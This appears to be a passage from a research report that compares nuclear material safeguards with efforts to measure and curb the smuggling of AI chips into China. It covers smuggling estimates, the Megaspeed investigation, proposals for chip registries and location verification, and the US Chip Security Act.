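| Iraq | Intelligence and wider inspections after a war | About a decade after the secret work began |

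The accounts revealed gaps at declared plants, but rarely their causes. To find them, staff had to open the gloveboxes at Tokai and look inside the cell at THORP. North Korea is the strongest argument for independent measurement, because inspectors with only its paperwork would have had little reason to doubt the 90 grams. Intelligence mattered most when the problem was somewhere inspectors were not already looking, as with Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group revealed in 2002. Intelligence from satellite images and defectors can also mislead, however.

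The division is not exact. In North Korea, the satellite images were useful partly because the samples had shown that something was missing. A false declaration also gives inspectors a specific claim to test, so accounts can help catch a liar even when the figures add up.

The table probably makes the system look better than it is, because it cannot include successful diversions that remain secret. It may also exaggerate the problems at ordinary plants, because the IAEA keeps most inspection results confidential and news outlets don't report on plants whose accounts balance every year.

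### Lost, stolen and trafficked material

The IAEA also collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. This database began as a record of trafficking, but the agency later widened it to cover lost, abandoned and improperly discarded material, according to American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. The latest totals, published in March 2026, cover 1993 to 2025:

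| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
| Intent unclear | 1,120 | 24% |
| Trafficking and malicious use absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |
| Total | 4,626 | 100% |

The IAEA's 359 cases include likely and attempted trafficking as well as confirmed trafficking. Most incidents in the largest group involve unauthorised disposal or shipment, or the discovery of an uncontrolled source. For example, a company might throw away an old industrial gauge, and a scrap dealer might melt it down with other metal. This can be dangerous, but it has little to do with building a nuclear bomb.

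Only about 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most seizures of material that could be used in weapons were of a few grams, and police last seized kilograms of it in 1994. These figures cover only what the authorities caught, and the IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded.

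Thefts are a small part of the total. Countries reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts, nearly 55% of them during authorised transport, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In more than 59% of the transport cases, or about 240, nobody has recovered the material. Only about 4% of all the thefts have a confirmed link to trafficking. Some thieves may have wanted only the vehicle or the metal container.

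Countries report incidents to the IAEA voluntarily, so trends are hard to interpret. In 2025, only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. A peak in 2006 and 2007 resulted from a change in one country's reporting practices.

### Why there is no global leakage rate

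Dividing these incidents by the world's stock of nuclear material would produce a meaningless number, because the stock is measured in kilograms and the database counts a stolen medical source and a seizure of plutonium as one incident each. Even if every report gave a weight, the total would omit thefts that went undetected or that governments chose not to report.

The plant accounts cannot fill the gap, because material unaccounted for (MUF) may still be inside the plant. At Tokai's fuel plant, MUF stood at 69 kg of plutonium in 1994 and fell below 10 kg by 1996 because the operator, PNC, cleaned its gloveboxes. At THORP, 190 kg of plutonium leaked from the pipes but stayed inside the building.

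Iran creates a bigger problem. An analyst could count none of its 440.9 kg as diverted, because there is no proof of diversion, or all of it, because nobody can verify where it is. Either choice would be arbitrary, and the two totals would differ by more than ten significant quantities.

The denominator is uncertain too. Countries with nuclear weapons keep most of their military material outside IAEA safeguards, and a secret programme like Iraq's would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator. A rate for one plant over one year can be meaningful if it is reported with its measurement error. For the world as a whole, the evidence shows at most that police have found very little weapons-usable material on the black market in the past thirty years.

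## How many AI chips escape export controls today

Every company that handles AI chips keeps records of them, but no registry combines those records. Researchers therefore have to use indictments, news reports and evidence from the Chinese black market to estimate how many chips have evaded export controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the most detailed estimate, *Diversion and resale*, in April 2026. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and the newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

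### Who keeps records of a chip

Nvidia designs its chips but pays foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Firms such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build the chips into servers, which they sell to data centre operators directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). Many operators then rent out the computing power.

| Who keeps the records | What they usually show | What they can miss |
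|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Chips made for each designer | Whom the designer is really working for |
| Chip designer | Sales to server makers and other direct customers | Later sales |
| Server maker | Each server's buyer and declared end user | Whether the declaration is true |
| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer | Where the server goes after that |
| Data centre operator | Installed equipment and tenants | Who is behind a tenant |
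| Customs authority | Declared shipments across the border | Goods under a false description |

Diversion can begin with the chip's manufacturer. By 2025 US authorities were investigating TSMC over chips it had made for Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. But most known cases involve finished servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, he said this happens after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer manufacturers.

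A government investigating a missing chip therefore has to ask several companies in turn, much as ATF does when it traces a gun, and it has to do so across borders. A chip might be made in Taiwan, sold by a Californian server maker to a Singaporean company and installed in Malaysia, where American investigators need local help to inspect it.

### What the export rules prohibit

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, using limits on arithmetic performance and on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

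In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, according to The Wire China (2026). Some months later, orders were still in what ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls "regulatory limbo." The newest generations of chips remain off limits to China.

Chinese companies could generally still rent advanced chips in other countries when Epoch AI published its estimate. The United States has since tightened its controls to prevent this, according to *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia* (Liew, 2026). In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

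Any count of smuggled chips depends on when export rules took effect. Shipping an H20 to China without a licence was legal in March 2025 but illegal in May. Epoch AI's estimate excludes rented chips, which may matter more than smuggled ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese users had remote access to about a million H100-equivalents abroad.

### The evidence from diversion

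Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips escape export controls. For the first, it looked at chips leaving the legal supply chain and built a database of twelve alleged cases from indictments and investigative reporting.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 27,000 | About 30,000 |
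| Total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

Two cases supply nearly 90% of the computing power in the database, and neither is settled.

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors charged several of the server maker's employees and arrested an executive. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed servers on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. They also allege that the front company could not have stored or used everything it ordered, and that brokers diverted most of the servers to China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion got there. It also had to guess the mix of chips, because the indictment gives values in dollars.

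These are still allegations. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that courts had not yet tested most of the claims in its database. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (November 2026) reports charges against 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations but gives no outcome for the Supermicro case or any other.

### The evidence from resale

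Epoch AI's second approach uses reports of sales inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and sellers can advertise fairly openly. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times reported nearly 100 shops. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips.

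To get from these reports to a total, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. A fairly typical combination would be 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips a year

Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from these vendors. To account for this, Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, which raises the estimate in the example to about 143,000 chips. Sales per vendor is the weakest input, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom.

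### The simulation and the detection rate

Epoch AI combined these assumptions in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting total. The median total was about 530,000 H100-equivalents based on the diversion evidence and about 700,000 based on the resale evidence.

The estimate of diverted chips depends most on the share of smuggling that journalists or the authorities have detected. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, mostly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also discover earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

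A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China. That makes about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
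|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives 10–80% as the 90% interval for the detection rate, but a note gives 10–60%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate.

Another reason the published interval is probably too narrow is that Epoch AI averaged each draw from the diversion side with one from the resale side, so a very low draw on one side was often offset by a higher one on the other. Averaging would be fine if the two sides were independent measurements, but five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence. It also produced a lower bound of 290,000, above the lower bounds of both separate estimates (180,000 and 230,000). Pooling the draws instead would have given an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

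The central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about a third of China's. The published interval is about 1.3% to 7% of the world total. Epoch AI thinks the true number is almost certainly above 300,000, because some smuggling must have gone undetected. This is likely, but its simulation allows a small chance of a lower number, mainly because the Megaspeed chips may not be missing.

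### Three estimates with shared inputs

Epoch AI's estimate is higher than two earlier ones but overlaps with both. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk adds an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison puts them in the same units:

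| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI thinks more of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as B200s.

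The three estimates share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and most of its sales volumes for 2024 from CNAS. ChinaTalk used the CNAS total for 2024 as its own and modelled 2025 in a similar way. Both later estimates also rely on the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro indictment. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

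ChinaTalk seems to have made a small error by counting CNAS's 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. Using Epoch AI's conversion would lower ChinaTalk's total through 2025 from 452,000 to about 415,000.

CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

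A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's total computing power from how much Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its estimate, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is nearly the same as ChinaTalk's count of supply. But smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of the supply count, so the two totals could be close even if the smuggling estimate were far too high or too low.

New cases can move the numbers considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro news and 312,000 after it.

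### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed offers a rare chance to reconcile one company's imports with its inventory. Bloomberg reported that the Singapore cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

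The gap is 37% of the imports, but the two numbers come from different sources and perhaps different dates. Some chips may have been in warehouses or on their way to a data centre when Nvidia made its list. Epoch AI therefore allowed for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips had reached China.

Nvidia's replies did not fully account for the missing chips. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the investigation, Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses, but would not say whether the number of chips there matched the number missing. In December, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again.

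Yet Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Huang now says that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Megaspeed may have become more cooperative before November, but if it didn't, Nvidia's public assurance that month was stronger than its inspections justified.

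Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census will be convincing only if it starts from suppliers' shipping records rather than Megaspeed's own inventory.

Some information about the supplier's orders is already public. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters story, lists orders that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed with Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese firm Inspur. The largest orders cover 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips and 249 Blackwell units. If the servers hold eight chips each and the Blackwell units are racks of 72, as their prices suggest, these orders total about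 70,000 chips, or half of the reported imports. Reuters could not establish which orders were fulfilled.

Megaspeed placed its largest order with the server maker Aivres, for $804 million of Blackwell equipment, in July 2025, the month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Aivres delivered the equipment, Nvidia's "no sell" list had little effect on Megaspeed, which could buy the same chips from Aivres.

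The records also suggest that Megaspeed bought servers to rent to the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres, and a separate agreement with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba covers the same number of computing modules. Renting the servers to Alibaba could have been legal if they stayed outside China.

The newest findings concern who owns and controls Megaspeed, as well as its inventory. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reports questions about whether the company is a front for the Chinese government. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found a network of owners who may have ties to China. According to Free Malaysia Today (2026), Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation, which left little time to investigate its owners.

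There is now also evidence of Blackwell chips in China. A Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese firms installed them in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte traced a 72-chip system found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. That system is a tiny fraction of 50,000 chips, and, as with a recovered gun, the recorded buyer is not necessarily the smuggler.

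The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026. They now need a licence to buy American technology, and The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) says the department will probably refuse one. The department cited a risk of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion happened. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

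The blacklisting may make the count harder. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, a large data centre operator, has cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the subsidiary has to move its servers, investigators will have to track them to new sites before they can reconcile the count.

The census result affects the estimate for all smuggling, not only for Megaspeed. That estimate is 612,000 in the rough calculation above, with a 25% detection rate. It falls to about 434,000 if the census finds every missing chip, and rises to about 790,000 if all of them went to China.

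### Comparing Malaysian and Chinese trade figures

Customs records could allow a similar reconciliation for a whole trade route by comparing China's recorded server imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's recorded server exports to China. If, to take made-up figures, China recorded $4 billion of imports over two years and Malaysia recorded only $1 billion of exports, the difference would be $3 billion.

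A gap in that direction would be consistent with smuggling. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide restricted chips from customs officers, but a Chinese importer has less reason to lie because selling them breaks no Chinese law. In June 2026 Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers described in the paperwork as computer parts. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that the servers contained AI chips worth about $13 million. If such a shipment got through and the Chinese importer declared it correctly, it would add to China's server imports but not to Malaysia's server exports.

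The discrepancy could also have innocent explanations. Countries often report different figures for the same trade because they classify goods or treat goods in transit differently. Malaysia might leave out servers that only pass through a free trade zone, while China counts them as coming from Malaysia. The totals would also include ordinary servers, which contain no AI chips and which anyone may sell to China.

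Investigators therefore could not treat the whole gap as smuggled chips. Even if smuggling explained the entire $3 billion gap, that money would buy only about 12,000 H100 servers at the price in Megaspeed's orders. Those servers would hold roughly 98,000 chips, well below Epoch AI's central estimate.

Individual shipments are better evidence but much harder to find. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi counted only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips, so the total would leave out careful smugglers.

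Malaysia has required a permit for exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, and exporters must give 30 days' notice, Fortune (2025) reports. Investigators can now compare permits with China's import records, and a large import with no matching permit would be a strong lead. The rule will be less effective against exporters who declare their servers as computer parts.

### False end users and inspections

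Many of the documented cases depended on a false statement about who the chips were for, the same deception used in a straw purchase of a gun. In October 2024 a company called Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, each with room for up to eight H100s. Its representative told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, according to court documents described by The Wire China.

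Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly misleading server suppliers in the same way. CNAS puts the value of the servers at $390 million. Fortune reports that the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and that Singapore's law minister did not know whether they had stayed there.

A buyer's address is a poor guide to who owns it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that both companies are Chinese-owned. Checking ownership would catch some front companies, but Chinese ownership does not prove diversion, and a seller that refused every Chinese-owned customer would turn away legitimate ones.

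Deceiving an on-site inspector is harder than falsifying a form, but an inspection shows only where the chips are that day. One broker's $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Smugglers have also reportedly misused serial-number labels to mislead inspectors.

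Nvidia may also have no contact with the people who use chips that data centres rent out. When a senator asked Huang about cloud companies whose customers might have links to China's military, he replied that those users were "not my customers". The cloud company knows who pays for the computing, but if that customer is a front, the cloud company's records will have the same false name as the server maker's.

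## Proposals to register AI chips and verify their location

A chip registry would combine the records that designers, server makers and data centres now keep separately. Each chip would have one entry, covering it from the factory until it is scrapped. Researchers have also proposed checking the entries remotely by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips, although its bill may allow much weaker methods.

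### What the registry would contain

After TSMC finished an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, for example, Nvidia would register the chip's identifier, model and date of manufacture. When a server maker bought the chip, the registry would list the server maker as its owner. If the server maker then sold the server to a data centre in Malaysia, the registry would record the new owner and the site where the chip should be running. The data centre would report if the chip broke, was sent for repair or reached the end of its working life.

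Without reports of damage and retirement, investigators would waste time looking for dead chips, because burnt-out chips and smuggled chips both go missing from where they should be. A dishonest owner could report working chips as scrap, so the registry keeper would need some evidence, such as the return of the dead chip to its maker.

Designers already have some of this information.

| Registry entry | What a designer such as Nvidia usually knows |
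|---|---|
| Identity | The model and identifier of every chip it has had made |
| First sale | The server maker or other direct customer |
| Later sales | Little, unless a customer reports them |
| Current location | Only what customers report or its own staff see on visits |
| Damage | Faulty chips that owners return, but not those they throw away |
| Retirement | Little |

A government that collected all these records would know which chips exist but often not who has them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

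Nvidia is starting to fill part of the gap with Fleet Intelligence, a tool introduced in 2025 that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, probably fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

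Proposals differ on who should keep a chip's registry entry up to date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would make the latest holder responsible for any diversion. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, even after several sales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET's design is safer against a dishonest reseller, who could otherwise break the chain of custody by not reporting a sale. The two proposals could be combined, with one body keeping the list and the latest holder liable for losses.

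### The identifier inside a chip

A label on a server is easy to read, but it can easily be moved. It identifies only the server, which typically holds eight AI chips, so it does not show whether somebody has taken the chips out.

To give a chip an electronic identifier, the maker stores a secret number, called a private key, in it at the factory and keeps a matching public key. To check the chip's identity, a computer sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with the private key, and the computer checks the signature with the public key. The chip never reveals the private key, and the random number is different each time, so a recording of an old answer is useless. Engineers call this attestation. It would block the method used by the makers of the fake Ozempic pens, who only had to copy numbers printed on genuine packs.

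The method depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. Another machine could then answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying chips by their hardware fingerprints, which do not depend on a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, a promising result, but a registry would have to distinguish millions of chips.

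According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia says the attestation that Fleet Intelligence relies on works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. This would also leave out older chips, including the H100s and H200s in many of the known smuggling cases.

### How a timed reply limits the distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends locating chips by signal delay. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. It stops the clock when the signed answer arrives. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

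maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is slower in optical fibre, at about 200,000 km a second, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because part of the route could be a radio link, which carries signals through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

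If the landmark server is in Singapore, a reply in 10 ms rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because light would take more than 17 ms to make the round trip even in a vacuum.

Locating a chip by signal delay is much less precise than using GPS but harder to fake, according to IAPS. A smuggler can delay a chip's response to make it look farther away, but cannot make a distant chip respond sooner than physics allows. This is useful because the owner of a smuggled chip wants it to look close to its registered address.

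### What a timed reply cannot show

A slow response proves little about a chip's location. A chip in Singapore might take 60 ms to respond to a server in the same city because of a congested network or an indirect route. The regulator then knows only that the chip is within 9,000 km of the server, an area that includes all of China. To narrow it down, the regulator would have to repeat the test, use other landmark servers or send an inspector.

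Every extra millisecond in the round trip also adds 150 km to the maximum distance. If a chip needs 4 ms to prepare its signature and the server cannot safely subtract that time, the limit grows by 600 km. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). In fibre, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond produces an error of that size.

An accuracy of 32 km is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not always from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It is also not enough to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Ruling out China is harder for chips close to it. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from the border, so a landmark server there could rule out China only if the chip replied in under 0.9 ms. A chip in the same city might reply that quickly, but one in another Vietnamese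 province probably could not.

A chip in a box cannot respond to a location check. Avellar points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a newer IAPS report, that signal delay reveals little about chips during shipping and storage. Some of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips may have been in warehouses, where this method could not have confirmed their location. A smuggled chip may also be running on a network with no connection to the landmark servers. The regulator therefore has to decide how long a chip may go without responding before somebody investigates.

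Even a prompt answer does not show who is using the chip. A location check would not flag a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are in Malaysia. This is a big omission, because rented chips may matter more than smuggled ones.

To find hidden customers, Avellar also proposes that exporters search company filings for concealed owners before a sale and compare the buyer's declared use with its actual business. The second check might have flagged the electrical-appliance maker whose broker ordered 2,400 H100s. But the ownership search happens only before export, so it would not reveal a change of control a year later.

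### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET assessed whether five categories of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report, explains the results in Tavenner's October 2026 interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*

| Category | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Meet all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspections | Not secure enough |
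| Video inspections | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation | Only signal delay meets all four criteria |

GPS and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to are two geolocation methods that failed. Some of the rejected methods were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

Avellar is more willing to use video. The report accepts that an owner could stage an inspection or generate a false video with AI, but suggests video as a cheaper second step when a timed reply looks wrong. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a check. Video may be adequate when the cause is probably a network fault, but an owner with 5,000 missing chips has a strong motive to fake it.

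CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips each should detect. In every scenario, signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. This is probably because a landmark server can repeat a check for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to each site. CSET expects signal delay's advantage to grow as companies install more chips.

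Each of the 10 million scenarios is a combination of assumptions, so running more will not correct a mistaken assumption that they all share. The assumption about how often smugglers can mislead the system matters most. For example, a hypothetical $10 million system that detects 1,000 diverted chips costs $10,000 per detection. If smugglers learn to deceive it nine times in ten, it detects only 100 chips, and the cost rises to $100,000 each. According to the news site Tech Times, which Voltgrid News cites, smugglers with enough resources could fake a permitted location.

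When an inspector opens a server and finds it empty, that is much closer to proof than a late or missing answer in the timing system. CSET therefore recommends treating such answers as leads and using inspections to investigate them.

CSET has reservations about the system. It writes that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and have received too little attention. The checks would make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling this would deter "unknowable". CSET also describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than IAPS's earlier estimate that a software-only system would probably cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate can hardly include the cost of investigating many leads.

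If Congress goes ahead, CSET would let companies begin with any method that meets the four criteria, and BIS could choose a mandatory one after a testing period. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, because of possible conflicts of interest. For example, Nvidia publicly vouched for the location of its customer Megaspeed's chips while questions about many of them remained open.

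### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally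 diverted", but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

The definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and one option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the choices as facility inspections, company attestations and timed signals. A company attestation here may be only a statement by the company, unlike the electronic attestation described above.

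The Act could therefore pass without giving regulators any timed signals. If the Commerce Department accepted inventories that owners compile themselves, exporters could comply with a method CSET considers insecure. It is also unclear how much choice companies would have. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose, but Rehman reads the March text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department.

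Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, and the IAEA uses short-notice inspections for this reason. But the quoted definition does not prevent the department from requiring surprise visits. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, though Avellar expects near-term methods to take about a year.

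Chips already abroad may be a larger gap. The quoted duty applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it apparently would not cover a chip that stays with its current owner. If that owner later sells the chip to a smuggler, neither is likely to declare the transfer.

The Chip Security Act is most likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). House and Senate leaders later agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add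 them on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that "or", the Commerce Department's later rules will matter more than the vote on the Act.

### Is the technology ready?

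The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The previous summer, the association and other industry bodies had asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and arrange a full feasibility review first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

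Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more confident in private. He said the company's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, Newsroom America reports.

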